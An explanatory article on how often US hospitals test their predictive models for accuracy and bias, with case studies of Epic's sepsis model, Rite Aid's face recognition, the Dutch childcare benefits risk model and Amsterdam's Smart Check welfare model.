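The survey asks what share of a hospital's predictive models anyone has evaluated with data from the hospital or its health system. ONC published these results for hospitals that use such models with their electronic health records:

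| Hospitals that tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| At least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

Some published figures look much lower. University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases* describes a study led by Paige Nong, which found from the 2023 answers that 61% of hospitals tested for accuracy and only 44% for bias. The study evidently counted hospitals that tested all or most of their models, since its results are close to ONC's 63% and 44%. Another 29% of hospitals had tested some or a few of their models for bias. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025) overlooks this group when it reports that 56% of hospitals "did not report evaluating for bias".

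The remaining differences are small and probably come from how each team chose its sample and handled missing answers. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports 62.6% and 45% from the same 2023 survey. For 2024, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 65.6% of hospitals tested most or all models for accuracy and 52.9% for bias. Its sample also included hospitals that run models outside the health record. About a third of the hospitals in the sample did not consistently test for accuracy, test for bias or monitor their models after launch.

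Many hospitals don't know whether they test their models. In 2024, 15% gave this answer about accuracy and 21% about bias. ONC seems to include these hospitals in the denominator of its percentages, which has the same effect as assuming that they don't test. If all of them tested most of their models for bias, the share of hospitals doing so would rise from 57% to 78%. If ONC had left them out, the share would be 57 / 79 = 72%. Only about 5% of hospitals said that they had tested none of their models for bias. But the chief information officer usually answers the survey, and a test that this person hasn't heard of may not have much influence on how the hospital uses the model.

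The survey probably overstates how much good testing goes on. Hospitals report on themselves, and only about half responded in 2024. The question gives equal false positive rates across races as an example of what to evaluate. But hospitals don't have to say which groups they compared, how many patients those groups included or what they did about the result, so a comparison based on a dozen patients counts as much as a careful audit.

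### Which hospitals test least

Independent hospitals are half as likely as those in a larger system to test all or most of their models for bias, and they have hardly improved:

| Type of hospital | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 31% |
| Part of a health system | 46% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 35% | 43% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 41% | 47% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% |
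| Uses the leading health-record vendor | 45% | 64% |
| Uses another vendor | 42% | 45% |

A health system can test a model once on all its patients, and each of its hospitals can then report that the model was tested. This saves work, but pooled results can hide a failure at one hospital, just as they hid differences between jobs in the hiring audits.

In Nong's study, hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that bought a model were less likely to test it, even though the developer had probably trained it on other hospitals' patients. The researchers' suggested reasons for skipping tests include cost, a lack of technical staff and the belief that nobody requires them, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t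 always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

Hospitals also tested less when they used models for billing or outpatient follow-up, perhaps because these uses seem less risky. They can still harm patients, as a scheduling tool examined by clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco suggests. The tool predicted which patients would miss appointments, partly from their ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. It then double-booked their slots, so anyone who did turn up might get less time with a doctor. The harm came from the double-booking, so the health system could keep the same predictions and decided instead to offer those patients flexible appointment times or help with transport or childcare.

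Some hospitals are adopting generative AI before they consistently evaluate the predictive models they already use. By 2025, 77% of hospitals used generative AI and 66% used predictive AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. Everson and colleagues found that 28% of the hospitals that did not consistently evaluate their predictive models were already using generative AI in 2024.

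### Testing in the US government

Comparable figures outside health care are scarce. The closest may be the US government's inventory of its own AI, although it counts systems rather than organisations. Government Executive (2026) reports that agencies listed 445 "high-impact" uses, meaning they could significantly affect the public. Many of these still concern health care, because the Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of them.

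A memo from OMB, the White House budget office, directs agencies to follow minimum risk management practices for these systems. The deadline was April 2026, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, which found that parts of the Justice Department had not finished their assessments. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* sorted the agencies' answers about testing before use:

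| Testing before use | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 45 | 10% |
| In progress | 82 | 18% |
| Not stated | 318 | 71% |

The table lets the public confirm testing for only one system in ten. Agencies left the answer out for 71% of systems, though they may still have tested some of them.

### A sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases

Individual cases are the best evidence of what happens when a test is skipped, because survey rates cannot show the consequences. The first case is a model that hundreds of US hospitals used to monitor patients for sepsis.

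Epic, whose health-record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018. It gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold. Staff then decided whether to examine or treat the patient.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. At a threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended, their published totals give these counts:

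| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The true positive rate was 33% (843 of 2,552), and the positive predictive value was 12% (843 of 6,971). Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each one whose care an alert might have improved.

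The missing test was a check on local patients using an independent definition of sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised, and even used antibiotics as an input. This is a proxy label problem, like the one in the health-cost algorithm. When the Michigan researchers excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened, the model lost much of its apparent accuracy.

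Epic disputed the study. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid response team, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It also argued that the model could have helped the 183 patients, which is fair if staff would have acted on the alerts. But the threshold can't explain an AUC of 0.63, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have raised the share of missed cases above 67%.

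The Epic sepsis model performed differently at other hospitals. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested it in two county emergency departments, where it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases and typically gave no advance warning (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024). Across nine hospitals, it did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Another hospital could not have predicted the model's performance there from Epic's figures or Michigan's.

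Nobody has established how many patients the model harmed. Doctors may have recognised sepsis without an alert in some of the 1,709 cases the model missed, and the study did not compare deaths with and without the model. The burden on staff is better documented. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* records that the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, early in the covid pandemic, after nurses reported too many of them.

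### What the second version fixed

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. All four systems had trained the new version on their own records, so a hospital that skips this step may not get the same results.

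Local testing is still necessary. The new model needed a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia to catch 60% of sepsis cases. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. Even at the right threshold, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The test excluded up to 30% of sepsis cases because the patients became ill within the first hour, before they had a blood count, and the model is unreliable without one.

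The AUC also depends on what counts as one prediction. These figures measure whether the model picked out the right patients at any point before sepsis began, but a nurse who gets an alert wants to know whether this patient is about to become ill. When Wong and colleagues counted every score separately and looked only four hours ahead, the AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a larger drop, from 0.86 per hospital stay to 0.62 per prediction.

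Wong and colleagues also ran a fairness audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance varied with each group's rate of sepsis, but they saw no major differences beyond that. This is reassuring for large groups but much less so for small ones. At Oregon Health & Science University, only 53 of the sepsis cases were in Black patients. In a group that size, a true positive rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 13 points. The audit also reported each group's typical score, which can help catch failures that AUC within groups misses.

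More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have tested it and found it worked for their patients. Others may lack the staff or money to replace it, and another published test would not help them much.

### Rite Aid's face recognition

From 2012 to 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores. The software compared shoppers with a database of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. When it found a match, it alerted employees, who might follow the customer, search them, tell them to leave or call the police.

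In a complaint filed in December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the accuracy of its facial recognition software before using it and had not tracked how often it was wrong. The FTC also alleged that the company had filled its database with poor-quality pictures, many from security cameras and employees' phones.

Even a very accurate program can produce many false alerts in this setting, because it compares every shopper with every picture. Suppose the database has 20,000 pictures and the program wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million. The chance of a false alert for each innocent shopper is then:

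1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^20,000 = 2%

A store with 1,000 customers a day would get about 20 false alerts daily. If one person from the database also came in and the program recognised them, 20 of the 21 alerts would be wrong. A short trial in one store, with someone checking each alert, would show this within days.

Rite Aid's results in stores suggest that a trial would have found serious problems. According to the FTC, the software once produced more than 900 alerts in five days for a single picture, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. The agency also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mostly White ones. Because this compares stores, it does not directly give the error rate for Black or Asian customers. Worse cameras or pictures in some stores could explain part of the gap. A test with volunteers of known ethnicity,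 like the one the National Physical Laboratory ran for British police, could have separated the effect of ethnicity from that of the cameras and pictures.

The FTC counted thousands of false matches but did not count how many led to a confrontation. In one case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another, they called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her to a picture of a White woman with blonde hair. Anyone who compared the two faces should have noticed that mistake, so better employee training might have prevented this harm even without better software.

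Rite Aid settled the case, so no court ruled on the allegations. The company disagreed with them and said the system was a pilot that ran in a limited number of stores and ended before the FTC began investigating. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the pictures and any algorithms built from them. If it later used another automated biometric system, it would have to test for errors and stop using the system if it could not control the risks.

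### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority began using a risk model in 2013 to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. The model was trained on past claims that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and it gave each new claim a risk score. Staff reviewed the claims with the highest scores but could not see why those scores were high.

One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. An evaluator could have raised the problem before launch just by reading the list of inputs, and could then have compared false positive rates for Dutch and non-Dutch parents. That comparison would probably have shown a gap, but this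 is an inference. The regulator based its finding on the use of nationality and did not need error rates.

Officials often demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefits or more because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and many parents went deeply into debt. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that officials, ministers, legislators and judges had contributed to an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

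The 40,000 includes people who came under suspicion through separate fraud investigations, for example because they used a particular childcare agency, so it is not a count of people whom the model wrongly flagged. The harshest part, the demand for full repayment, came from how officials and courts interpreted the law. If the model had flagged honest parents of every nationality at the same rate, the harm would have been spread more evenly, but a small mistake could still have ruined a family. A bias test could have exposed the discrimination, but making a false positive bearable would have required a change in the repayment rules.

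### Amsterdam tested its model and stopped

Amsterdam knew this history when it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and MIT Technology Review published a joint investigation of the project in June 2025, after the city gave them access to the model and its test results.

The developers used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, sex and age. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. When they tested it for bias, it still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants, because other characteristics carried some of the same information as nationality.

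The city then reweighted the training data. In a standard version of this method, each past case gets the weight:

weight = (group's share of cases × outcome's share of cases) / share of cases with both

Suppose 1,000 past investigations found problems in 240 of 400 cases involving non-Dutch applicants and 240 of 600 involving Dutch applicants. The rates are 60% and 40%, and the overall rate is 48%. A non-Dutch case with a problem gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.48 / 0.24 = 0.8, and one without a problem gets 0.4 × 0.52 / 0.16 = 1.3. The weighted rate for non-Dutch applicants is (240 × 0.8) / 400 = 48%. The same calculation raises the rate for Dutch applicants to 48%, so the model no longer learns that one group is more suspicious.

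After this change, the gap by nationality largely disappeared in the city's tests. Amsterdam then piloted the model on real applications in 2023 rather than putting it into full use. In the pilot, the bias returned in the other direction, with Dutch applicants and women now more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model also did not clearly outperform the caseworkers it was meant to help.

One likely reason is that the training data covered only people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered everyone who applied, and weights that balance the first group may not balance the second. Chance may also have contributed, since a short pilot produces few confirmed errors for each group. Either way, the test on past data wrongly predicted how the model would behave, and the city found out only because it ran a second test under real conditions.

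The alderman in charge ended the project in November 2023. Unlike a nurse with an unreliable sepsis alert, he had both the test results and the authority to act on them.

Testing did not settle whether Amsterdam should have built the model at all. The city's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, had opposed it from the start, partly because it treated applicants as suspects, and lower error rates would not have resolved that objection. Stopping the model also did not make the old process fair. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, and the city could test their choices the same way, by comparing false positives by nationality and sex.
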